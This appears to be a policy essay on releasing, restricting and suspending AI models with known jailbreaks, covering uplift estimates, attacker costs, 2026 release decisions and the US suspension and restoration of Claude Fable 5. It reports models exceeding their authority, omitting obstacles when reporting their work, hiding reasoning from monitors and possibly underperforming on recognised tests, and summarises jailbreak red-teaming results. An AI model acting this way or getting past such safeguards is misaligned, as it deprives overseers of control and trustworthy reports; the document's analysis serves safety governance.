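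Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across patient and impatient attackers. Staff calculate the risk with the guarded model and with no model, and the difference is the uplift in expected harm.

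In the formula, safeguards delay an attacker's success. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 60 requests and can make three a day, so the work takes 20 days with an unguarded model. If getting past the safeguards takes another 40 days, the attacker needs 60 days for the same chance of success. If half of all attackers would persist for 20 days but only a tenth would persist for 60, the safeguards stop four out of five of the attackers who would have persisted long enough without them.

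The developer releases the model only if the estimated risk is below a threshold chosen in advance. After release, red-teamers keep looking for jailbreaks, including on social media and black markets, and staff update the estimate. If the estimate is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a one-month response was fast enough.

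The month is an arbitrary choice, as they acknowledge, and it would be far too long for an attack that takes only days. This is a serious limitation in cybersecurity. RBC-Ukraine's *GPT-6 Astra зламала найскладніший кібертест британського уряду* reports that the fastest run of *Zero Energy* took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. For attacks like this, the developer has to rely on blocking and monitoring that work within minutes.

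Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Nobody knows how many people try to build a biological weapon each year or how long they keep trying. But writing down the guesses lets critics dispute specific ones and lets staff see which could change the decision.

### Anthropic's argument for releasing in 2025

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is an early published argument of this kind, though it does not estimate the total risk. Level 3 was the company's standard for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic thought nobody could quantify that risk from real-world statistics. Instead, it required itself to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. It explicitly rejected requiring safeguards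 to be 100% effective.

Anthropic expected an attacker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worried most about a universal jailbreak that anyone could find online. In the HackerOne challenge, the four participants who got through all eight questions each needed at least 33 hours and averaged 50. To fix a weakness, Anthropic could build a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in one to two hours, although deploying it could take days. In a test on earlier red-teaming data, a classifier retrained this way cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%, but its false positive rate on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

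From this evidence, Anthropic forecast that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on 10–20% of days or less, which is at most 73 days a year. Anthropic considered this acceptable because an attacker with a months-long project would keep losing access, and because jailbreaks usually made the model's answers worse.

The strength of this argument depends on how much an attacker can do on one of the open days. Someone who knows what to ask could put several dozen questions to a model in an afternoon. Anthropic acknowledged that a novice might quickly obtain a useful plan and then carry it out without AI. It thought this less likely than a long project that needs repeated advice, but did not claim to be confident.

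The evidence is also dated, because the participants attacked older classifiers than the ones Anthropic deployed, and UK AISI has since built jailbreaks of newer models within hours. Still, the forecast of one day in five to ten is much more useful than a general assurance, because readers could check it against a record of the days on which a public jailbreak worked. Every developer could publish such a forecast at launch and the record a year later.

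### What an attacker would have to pay

Hours of red-teaming are hard to compare between companies, since one tester may be ten times as good as another. FAR.AI instead compared four models by the dollar cost of attacking them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives costs of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, assuming an attacker who combines known techniques at random. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini.

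An experienced red-teamer then put together 500 combinations by hand. Of these, 385 were universal for Grok in at least one of the five fields tested, and 231 were for Gemini. At those rates, a skilled attacker would need only one or two tries. Neither method broke Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The $14,000 minimum that Timm and colleagues give for those two models applies only to random search.

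Developers should look at these results field by field. The red-teamer's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for the earlier Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3. A company could reasonably release a model's biology functions and hold back its cyber functions, or the reverse.

A low attacker cost is strong evidence for withholding a model, but a high cost is much weaker evidence for releasing it. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case has up to $30,000, so they could still afford a jailbreak with a minimum cost of $14,000. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which are among the most powerful. This probably helps explain why they found nothing for GPT-5.6 Sol when UK AISI broke GPT-5.6 repeatedly. Their automated grader missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks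 in a validation sample, and it didn't check whether the answers were accurate. The dollar figures also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures persistence in another way. The model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of n attempts. OpenAI tested Astra this way without the classifiers that protect the public product. Developers could turn the measure into a release criterion by testing the whole product and announcing the number of attempts and the pass mark beforehand.

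### What a two-month hold is worth

An invented example shows how a developer might weigh these risks. Suppose 50 serious attackers a month try to misuse a new model. Each has a 2% chance of getting a working jailbreak, and each working jailbreak has a 1% chance of leading to a $10 billion disaster that would not have happened otherwise:

50 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.01 disasters a month

This is about one disaster every eight years, or $100 million of expected harm a month. The developer has a repair that would cut the 2% to 0.2%, but it needs two months to build it. If the company releases the model now, its first two months on the market carry $200 million of expected harm. If the company waits for the repair, they carry $20 million, so the hold averts $180 million. (If the company will retire the model on the same date either way, the hold also removes two months of exposure, and it averts the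 full $200 million.)

The result is only as reliable as the guesses it is based on. The hold averts anywhere from $18 million, if the chance that a jailbreak leads to disaster is 0.1%, to $1.8 billion, if the chance is 10%. No one has the data to say which figure is closest. If two of the inputs are each ten times too high, the result is 100 times too high.

Waiting also delays the new model's benefits to users. Suppose it is worth $5 a month more than the current one to each of ten million people. A two-month hold then costs them $100 million, which is less than the $180 million it averts. But if the chance of disaster is 0.5% rather than 1%, the hold averts only $90 million and is no longer worthwhile, so an error too small to detect in that one guess can reverse the decision.

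Withholding the model is worthwhile only if the harm from a month of exposure would exceed the benefit of a month of use. The length of the hold doesn't change this comparison, because the harm averted and the benefit lost both grow with time. The developer has an incentive to favour release, since it earns revenue from every month of use while other people would suffer most of a $10 billion disaster. This is a good argument for having someone outside the company check the inputs to this comparison.

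### Restricting access instead of waiting

A developer can also release most of a model and restrict its riskiest functions to verified users. Suppose that during the two months of repair, this prevents 80% of the expected harm and reduces the benefit to users by 10%. The table shows the harm prevented minus the benefit lost.

| Chance that a working jailbreak leads to disaster | Net value of a full hold | Net value of restricted release |
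|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −$82 million | +$6 million |
| 1% | +$80 million | +$150 million |
| 10% | +$1.70 billion | +$1.59 billion |

Restricted release is better than withholding the model until the chance of disaster reaches about 4.5%. Above that, the 20% of harm it fails to prevent outweighs what users gain. Restricted release is also a safer choice for a developer that can't tell which row describes its situation, because it has a positive value in all three.

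Developers can reserve some functions for verified users, but verified and ordinary users often have the same underlying model with different safeguards. If an attacker can jailbreak the public version and reach the reserved functions, the identity checks protect very little. Giving the public a separate, weaker model would avoid this problem, but it would also take away much of what users want from the new model.

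Verification can also fail. In its 2025 report, Anthropic described checking that an organisation is legitimate, complies with Anthropic's policies and keeps its own systems secure before exempting it from the classifiers. An attacker could still gain access by deceiving the staff who do the checks or stealing an approved customer's credentials, so Anthropic monitors exempt accounts and pays outside firms to watch for leaked keys. Independent researchers with no employer to vouch for them may struggle to get access.

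A staged release limits the number of users as well as the available functions. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it gave access to some cybersecurity customers first and other paying customers later, and it excluded people on the free and cheapest plans, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Having fewer early users means fewer attackers and fewer conversations to monitor. Excluding free accounts also makes bans more effective, because a banned attacker has to pay for each new account.

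### What OpenAI and Anthropic decided in 2026

| Model | Main concern | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 | Strong attack capabilities | Selected users only |
| GPT-5.6 | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of UK AISI's tests | Preview, then broad release |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical cyber capability | Delayed in August, released in September with the strongest cyber functions restricted |
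| GPT-6.1 Astra | Exceeding its authority and reporting poorly on its work | Shelved in September |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical cyber capability and weaker resistance to jailbreaks | Released in November with stricter refusals |

Anthropic relied mainly on choosing who could use Mythos. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so a jailbreak of it matters less than a malicious or careless customer. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos in UK AISI's cyber tests. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards that the institute had broken in six hours. Both companies could have been acting reasonably if they had different confidence in their safeguards, but GPT-5.5 would have been much easier for an attacker to get.

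GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of a release with known weaknesses. The security company Penligent reports that some of UK AISI's jailbreaks took only hours to develop, worked on long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them, and seemed to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks it knew about, but UK AISI expected to find similar ones.

OpenAI argued that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards put barriers along the whole chain, so an attacker who completed one step would still fail at a later one. This is plausible for an attack with many stages, but a universal jailbreak that works on long tasks can get past several barriers at once. The decision to release is easier to defend on uplift, since GPT-5.6 Sol never completed *Zero Energy*, than on the effort needed to find the next jailbreak, where GPT-5.6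 did badly.

OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks in August while it strengthened protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model itself. By 1 September, OpenAI considered the safeguards sufficient. On its own, the model refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For accounts that seemed risky, OpenAI had the model refuse a wider range of requests and extended its monitoring across conversations. It limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first and planned to admit more defenders later through the Daybreak Blue programme.

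OpenAI was still running a new round of red-teaming when it announced this conclusion, and it released the model two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had by then completed new rounds of automated attacks and checked Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing. It also acknowledges that Astra was better than its predecessor at hiding its reasoning from monitors when testers told it to. This ability matters more when a model exceeds its authority than when a human attacker uses a jailbreak, but OpenAI's safeguards had to deal with both.

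OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was dissatisfied with how well the model was "staying within scope and authorization" and how it described its work to users, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). These problems were unrelated to jailbreaks, so the case shows that OpenAI will cancel a release over safety, but not how severe a jailbreak would have to be for it to do so.

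GPT-6.2 Astra followed nearly two months later, on 17 November. In between, OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed after cutting off their internet access. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the new model's system card, which reports that the model resisted jailbreaks less well in some tests. OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests the model refuses. It also planned to limit the version with fewer cyber refusals to a smaller, separately approved group called Daybreak Red. According to RBC-Ukraine, UK AISI had tested a pre-release version, and OpenAI says it applied stricter cyber safeguards at launch.

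The published reasons for releasing GPT-6.2 don't fully match the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. On most alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends, GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra. But it was more likely than Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, which sounds close to one of the faults in GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may well have been better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, but to show that, OpenAI would have to publish both models' results on the same test, along with the pass mark.

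The evidence on biological uplift was also mixed. GPT-6.2 scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's own general biology tests, but the outside testers Sequitur Research found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and therefore did worse on them, deliberately or not. That is speculation, but OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A developer should therefore be cautious about relaxing a safeguard because of a low score.

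### Arguments against waiting

The most common argument for releasing a flawed model is that a rival or an open-weight model will soon match it. This weakens the case for withholding a model for long, as GPT-5.5 and Mythos show. But attackers gain from a rival's model only if they can get past its safeguards, so the developer should name the rival and show that it is as capable and as easy to break as its own model. FAR.AI's hundredfold range in the cost of breaking safeguards suggests that often only some rivals will meet this test.

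A rival's release makes a hold less useful, but ordinary users also lose less from the hold because they can use the rival's model instead. The company that waits still loses revenue, so a developer that calls a hold pointless because competitors are close behind may be worried mainly about its market share rather than the public.

Another argument for release is that defenders need the model. OpenAI argued this for GPT-5.6 because its tests suggested the model was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks. If so, broad access would let defenders repair their systems before attackers caught up. *GPT-5.6*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI conceding that this opportunity may narrow as models get better at attacking.

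This is a strong argument for giving defenders access, but a weaker one for giving it to everyone on the same day. Many organisations take months to install a patch, so defenders benefit from a head start, which verified access can provide. A head start for large companies leaves out small hospitals with no security staff and volunteers who maintain free software, so a developer that restricts access should make a special effort to include them. The argument is weaker still in biology, because producing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than patching a server.

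Ordinary users also lose out when a release is delayed. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Scientists and businesses that had to wait for gains like these could still use GPT-6 Astra, so their loss was the difference between the two models. A developer that counts the new model's entire value as the loss from a delay will greatly overstate that loss.

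A fourth argument is that only wide use reveals how people will attack a model. Timm and colleagues attribute the best safeguards they tested to more than a year of repeated improvement, much of it while the products were on the market. A company that never released anything would learn more slowly. But a company can learn a good deal from a preview with a few thousand monitored users or from a bounty for jailbreaking a guarded copy, and a jailbreak that appears there will reach far fewer attackers.

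Coordinated pausing is an answer to the argument about rivals. Under this proposal, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses certain work and notifies the other developers, who pause related work too. They all resume once they have adequate safeguards. Applied to jailbreaks, companies whose models share a severe flaw would hold their next releases until each had repaired it. No company would then fall behind competitors by being careful, and attackers couldn't switch to another model.

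Competing companies that agreed to withhold models would have to trust each other's test results or let an outside body check them. Their agreement could also break competition law unless a government approved it, and it would not bind companies that refused to join or people who had already downloaded an open-weight model. Bloomberg notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both said it would make sense to pace development, but it is much harder to agree on which finding should stop a release.

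A common minimum standard may be easier to achieve than a common pause. FAR.AI has proposed that models should at least resist widely available attacks, and it says developers can meet this standard with defences that other companies already use. In its July tests, the two models that broke for under $300 came from companies that could have copied those defences. If governments or large customers refused to buy models that fail such a standard, the weakest developers would have a commercial reason to catch up. Other developers would then find it harder to justify an early release by arguing that attackers can just use a weaker model.

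## Suspending a released model and restoring it

A developer that releases a model with known weaknesses has to be ready to restrict it later. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) set out an early plan for this, based on how computer security teams respond to break-ins. They advise developers to prepare several responses in advance, so that staff don't have to choose between doing nothing and shutting the model down.

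### Responses short of suspension

O'Brien and colleagues sort the responses into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, limits on what it can do, bans on certain applications, and shutdown. In June 2026, CNAS proposed a shorter range for the US government to choose from after a jailbreak. It runs from patching the jailbreak, through broader corrections to the safeguards and identity checks, to cutting off public access. The table combines the two lists into six main responses, in rough order of disruption.

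| Response | Evidence that justifies it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the safeguards while the model stays available | Staff have reproduced the jailbreak, but it gives little uplift or few people can use it | The jailbreak works until the patch is ready |
| Switch off a function, such as web browsing | The attack fails without that function | Everyone who relied on the function loses it |
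| Route risky requests to a weaker model | The danger lies in a subject that a classifier can recognise, and the weaker model gives little uplift there | A jailbreak may also deceive the classifier that does the routing |
| Limit access to verified users | The jailbreak gives high uplift, and staff cannot yet block it reliably | Attackers can steal verified accounts |
| Return everyone to the previous model | The previous model resists the attack or is much less capable | The previous model may have flaws of its own |
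| Suspend the model | The jailbreak gives high uplift, attackers have it or soon will, and milder steps would fail | Every user loses the model |

CNAS assesses a jailbreak's severity partly by its depth, meaning whether it works in a single exchange, in a longer conversation or throughout a long autonomous task. Depth helps the developer choose a response. If a jailbreak is dangerous only in long autonomous tasks, the developer can switch those off and keep ordinary chat available.

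Limits on use can also slow an attack. If it needs 2,000 exchanges with the model, a cap of 100 a day per account makes it take 20 days, although an attacker with 20 accounts could still finish in one day.

The developer should have evidence that a milder response would not be enough before choosing a more disruptive one. Suppose a jailbreak causes $5 million of expected harm a day. Routing risky requests to a weaker model would prevent 90% of that harm and cost users $1 million a day in lost help. Suspension would prevent all of it and cost users $10 million a day. The total daily loss is $5 million if the developer does nothing, $1.5 million with routing and $10 million with suspension, so suspension is the worst option. It would be better than routing only if the jailbreak caused more than $90 million of harm a day.

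O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case that would justify suspension. Attackers use a leaked model to write new jailbreaks for a company's product faster than the company can block them, and the product gives out instructions for a dangerous pathogen. The company considers keeping the model available to trusted customers, but withdraws it completely because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

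Choosing well in an emergency requires preparation. *Deployment corrections* recommends setting thresholds in advance, and *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that developers need continuous logging to know when a model has crossed one. Staff also need to know who may act. On Toyota's production lines, any worker could pull a cord to stop the line, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that AI developers consider sharing authority in a similar way. A developer that has promised customers a minimum uptime may feel pressure to restore a dangerous model, so the contract should make an exception for emergencies.

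### How the US government came to restrict Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. In the weeks before, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

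Amazon's researchers then used their jailbreak to get Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and write one piece of exploit code. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other senior officials. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) says it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests at the government's request.

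Amazon was Anthropic's largest investor, its main supplier of computing and a competitor. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) asks why Amazon would do such damage to a company in which it had invested so much. Concern about the model is one possible reason, and Jassy may not have expected the government to react so strongly.

Senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. Amodei told them the problem was limited and specific. Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026) on 14 June.

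At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a government licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Because Anthropic could not check nationality, it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

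According to Reuters, the reason Lutnick gave in the letter was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Most public discussion gave a different reason. Lutnick relied on a power over emerging technologies that the Commerce Department had apparently never used before, and export control experts doubted that this power covered a model that customers use remotely.

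### The government's case and Anthropic's reply

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account the next day. He said "a highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from Mythos. According to Sacks, officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware reports that Sacks said the administration issued the order reluctantly and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

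CNAS supports part of this account, reporting that the order came after Anthropic "did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model". But officials had some reason to hurry. The jailbreak report came from a company with strong technical staff and a large financial stake in Anthropic's success. It concerned a model built on one that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. If the jailbreak had been as serious as officials feared, attackers could have done a lot of damage during two weeks of testing.

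Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Its main evidence came from comparing Fable 5 with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also tested eight other models on the single piece of exploit code, and all of them, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. The company concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work within its safety margin.

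Some outsiders agreed. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, who said the company was not paying her. She told The Atlantic that Fable 5 had been "working as intended" for cyberdefence (quoted in Willison, 2026). An open letter asking the government to lift the order had 126 signatures when SC Media reported on it. Its signatories argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but not uniquely so.

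SC Media also quotes critics of the letter. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, said the letter's statements contradicted each other. Davi Ottenheimer opposed the government's order too, but accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had previously described as a threat.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the particular answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little or no uplift. It is much weaker evidence about the technique, because someone using it on harder targets might have found flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss. A better test, which nobody seems to have published, would use planted vulnerabilities to compare the jailbroken Fable 5 with Mythos 5 and several weaker models. The officials' concern would be justified if the jailbroken Fable 5 found about as many flaws as Mythos 5 and far more than the weaker models, while Anthropic would be right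 if the jailbroken model found no more than Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's argument against a recall was also stronger than any argument against a quick interim fix. Anthropic itself said the technique produced something its classifiers should have blocked. When the order came, the company had already reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the government's concern. It could probably have begun sending more cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 within hours or days, while outside testers examined the technique. That would have annoyed many programmers, but far less than losing the model did.

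The government's order was also poorly suited to stopping a jailbreak. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, so if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the order would have left the flaw open to every American user. Concern about foreign access better explains why the order also covered Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, a concern that patching Fable 5 would not have addressed.

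### What nobody has independently settled

The severity of the jailbreak is still in dispute. Anthropic designed and ran the published comparison. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 June that officials claimed the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, but the officials have not published evidence for this. Moussouris gave an outside opinion on the report, but reading a report doesn't test how far a technique can go.

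Accounts also differ on how many jailbreaks there were. CNAS says researchers at Amazon and several other companies had reportedly jailbroken the model, and Semafor also mentions warnings from other companies. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. If there were others, Anthropic's comparison may not have covered them.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic refused to act or lacked the time. According to IBTimes UK, a source familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat. That is hard to reconcile with 24 hours of talks, unless officials did not describe the problem as a national security threat in their first calls or the 90 minutes began only with a final demand.

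The hardest question is why the government issued the order. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had blacklisted the company on national security grounds. The administration's side denies that this dispute influenced the order, and the public evidence doesn't show otherwise. Still, a government that restricts a company it is already in a dispute with needs unusually clear evidence if it wants outsiders to trust the decision.

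### The terms of the return

The government restored access in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5. Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could also use it. His letter did not mention Fable 5, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. This order makes sense if the government's main concern was who could use the model, since it had a list of the institutions.

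On 30 June, the government lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Fable 5 returned first to Anthropic's own products and later to other companies' cloud services. Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved US organisations at first, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

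Anthropic worked closely with the government on the new cyber classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also produces more false positives, and that any information that still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8.

But Anthropic says other models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities, so someone who repeats Amazon's requests may get much the same answer from that weaker model. If Anthropic is right about the flaw, the new classifier adds almost no protection against the reported uses. It would help mainly if the technique could have been extended to tasks that only Fable 5 can do.

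Anthropic reports that CAISI's testers found both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". This is useful support from outside the company, but only Anthropic's account of it is public. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, so it was not independent of the government's side of the dispute. If CAISI did find the old safeguards that strong, its tests provide little support for the decision to suspend the model.

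The new classifier was only part of the agreement. A letter from Lutnick, which Sobhan (2026) describes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, says that Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own list is more specific:

- **Early access.** Government testers will get expanded access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before broad release. Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside them.
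- **Information sharing.** Anthropic will quickly notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the safeguards it builds in response so that others can test them. Officials will also see its reports on malicious users before publication.
- **Joint research.** The company will provide staff and computing power for research on AI security.
- **A common standard.** It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and testing.

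Sacks had named only one condition, a patch. Most of these commitments concern future models, so the conditions for restoring Fable 5 seem to have grown during the negotiations. Early access is valuable because a flaw is much easier to deal with when it is found before release. But a company that expects officials to add conditions later has less reason to believe that a quick repair will end a suspension.

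The dispute also affected OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a short list of partners approved by the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". Anthropic has since continued the Fable line. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the latest version is available to individual subscribers and developers.

### How to end a suspension

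Whoever suspends a model should say on the same day what condition must be met to restore it. The condition needs to be more specific than "once the jailbreak is patched", because the developer and officials can disagree about what counts as patched. For Fable 5, a measurable condition might have been that, with either the reported technique or an outside tester's variants of it, the model found no more planted vulnerabilities than Opus 4.8 could. If officials also want commitments about future models, they can negotiate those without keeping the current model offline.

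Someone outside the company should then retest the model, preferably a body that did not order the suspension. O'Brien and colleagues describe a precedent in vaccine trials. When a participant falls ill, an independent safety board can investigate and recommend whether to restart the trial, and regulators review its recommendation. This can be slow, as AstraZeneca found when it needed approval from regulators in several countries. To avoid such delays, CAISI and UK AISI could test an AI model at the same time and work to a deadline. Publishing both results would also make it harder for the company or the government to choose the more convenient one.

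The developer can restore access in stages, beginning with users whom it knows and who lose most from the suspension. The length of a stage should depend on how many conversations it produces. If an attack appears in one in 100,000 conversations and monitoring always catches it, the developer needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance of detecting it. If monitoring catches only half of these attacks, the developer needs about 600,000. A small group of trusted users might take months to produce that many, and they are also less likely to attack the model. A first stage with no detected attacks is therefore weak evidence that the public release will be safe, though it can reveal false positives quickly.

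Closer monitoring should begin during the suspension. Staff can search stored conversations to find out whether anyone used the reported technique before the model went offline. Anthropic's 30-day storage period made this fairly urgent, because conversations from launch day could have been deleted by 9 July, eight days after Fable 5 returned. Anthropic's account of the episode does not mention such a search. After the model returns, staff should look for variants of the technique, especially for several accounts trying similar wordings.

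The terms should also include a trigger for suspending the model again. Lutnick's letter allows the department to reimpose restrictions if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Almost anything could count as a change of circumstances, so neither the company nor its customers can predict when restrictions will return. A clearer trigger would be a jailbreak that an outside body has reproduced, that gives high uplift, and that the developer has failed to block within a stated time. Officials would still need an exception for an attack in progress, but they could commit to explaining its use within a few days.

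Finally, both sides should publish an account of what happened, including the number of tests, the results for every model in the comparison and the reasons for the decision, but leaving out details that would help someone repeat the attack. The account should also explain why earlier testing did not prevent the problem. The government had examined Fable 5 before launch, so either its testers missed the technique, or they found something similar and considered it acceptable. Better testing would solve only the first of these problems.

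### The costs of a suspension

Customers lost both models with almost no warning. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former US deputy national cyber director, said many were using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. She warned that the restriction gave them less time to prepare before attackers made full use of similar models. Broad restrictions on foreign nationals could also split security teams, many of which depend on staff from other countries.

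Korman replies, fairly, that most defenders never had access to Mythos. They did have Fable 5, but its classifiers already blocked much security work. The loss was probably large for a small group of organisations and modest for most other defenders, who mainly lost a better programming assistant.

The damage could have been much worse if Fable 5 had been on sale for a year. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, when few other products depended on either model. O'Brien and colleagues, who give these examples, worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once it is part of many other products. To reduce the harm from a suspension, they propose that developers and customers in critical services agree on a fallback in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. The developer should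 also contact those customers first. A hospital needs to know at once that its system for sorting patient messages has stopped working, while a student can read about the suspension on the company's website.

A suspension can also do more harm than the flaw it addresses. If Anthropic's comparison is correct, anyone who wanted the output in Amazon's report could still get it from Opus 4.8, which remained on sale throughout. Suspending Fable 5 would then have deprived its users of the model while attackers kept that capability. It would have been worthwhile only if the technique could do considerably more than Amazon demonstrated. Officials couldn't have known for certain on 12 June whether it could. That uncertainty could justify a few days of precaution, but that reason weakens each day that testers have access to the evidence.

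Fear of suspension may discourage companies from working with the government to find flaws in their models or telling it about flaws they find themselves. A legal expert who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government asked why a developer would cooperate voluntarily if it thought official testing was inaccurate and could lead to such drastic action. Outside researchers may also hesitate to report a flaw they want repaired if the report could take a product away from millions of people. A competitor, however, might exaggerate a minor flaw to get a rival's model withdrawn.

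A predictable process would reduce all these problems. Jassy took Amazon's concerns to cabinet-level officials, who had to judge a technical claim within a day or so. Under the standing process CNAS proposes, CAISI and the National Security Agency would check such reports before the government chose a response. The severity scales companies have drafted since June would give the agencies a common way to describe the result. Competitors would also find it harder to exaggerate, because the agencies would check their claims first.

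A developer that suspends a model may lose customers to a less careful rival, even when the suspension is justified. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies could share this risk by adapting the mutual insurance clubs that shipowners use. Members would pay into a fund that covers part of the loss when one of them has to withdraw a model. The club would need strict rules, because a company with good insurance might take less care before release.

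Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to shut off foreign customers' access a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needs its own AI systems. If customers abroad turn to open-weight models that they can run themselves, future suspensions will have less effect.

### What a recall cannot reach

A suspension stops new requests but can't take back what the model has already produced, so an attacker who obtained working attack code on 11 June still had it on 13 June. When a jailbreak has revealed vulnerabilities in real software, telling the software's maintainers so they can fix them may be more urgent than suspending the model. CNAS lists this kind of help among possible government responses.

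Suspension also depends on the developer controlling every copy of the model, so it can't stop a thief who has stolen the weights from using them. Cloud companies that host the model have to withdraw it at the same time as the developer, so the developer's contracts should require this.

Open-weight models present the same problem on a much larger scale. O'Brien and colleagues say that their proposed restrictions are largely unenforceable for these models. A developer can delete the official download page, but people who already have the weights can still use and share them. Large cloud companies could make a dangerous model harder to run at scale by refusing to host it, but anyone with suitable hardware could still run it privately. No government could have withdrawn Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model in Anthropic's comparison.

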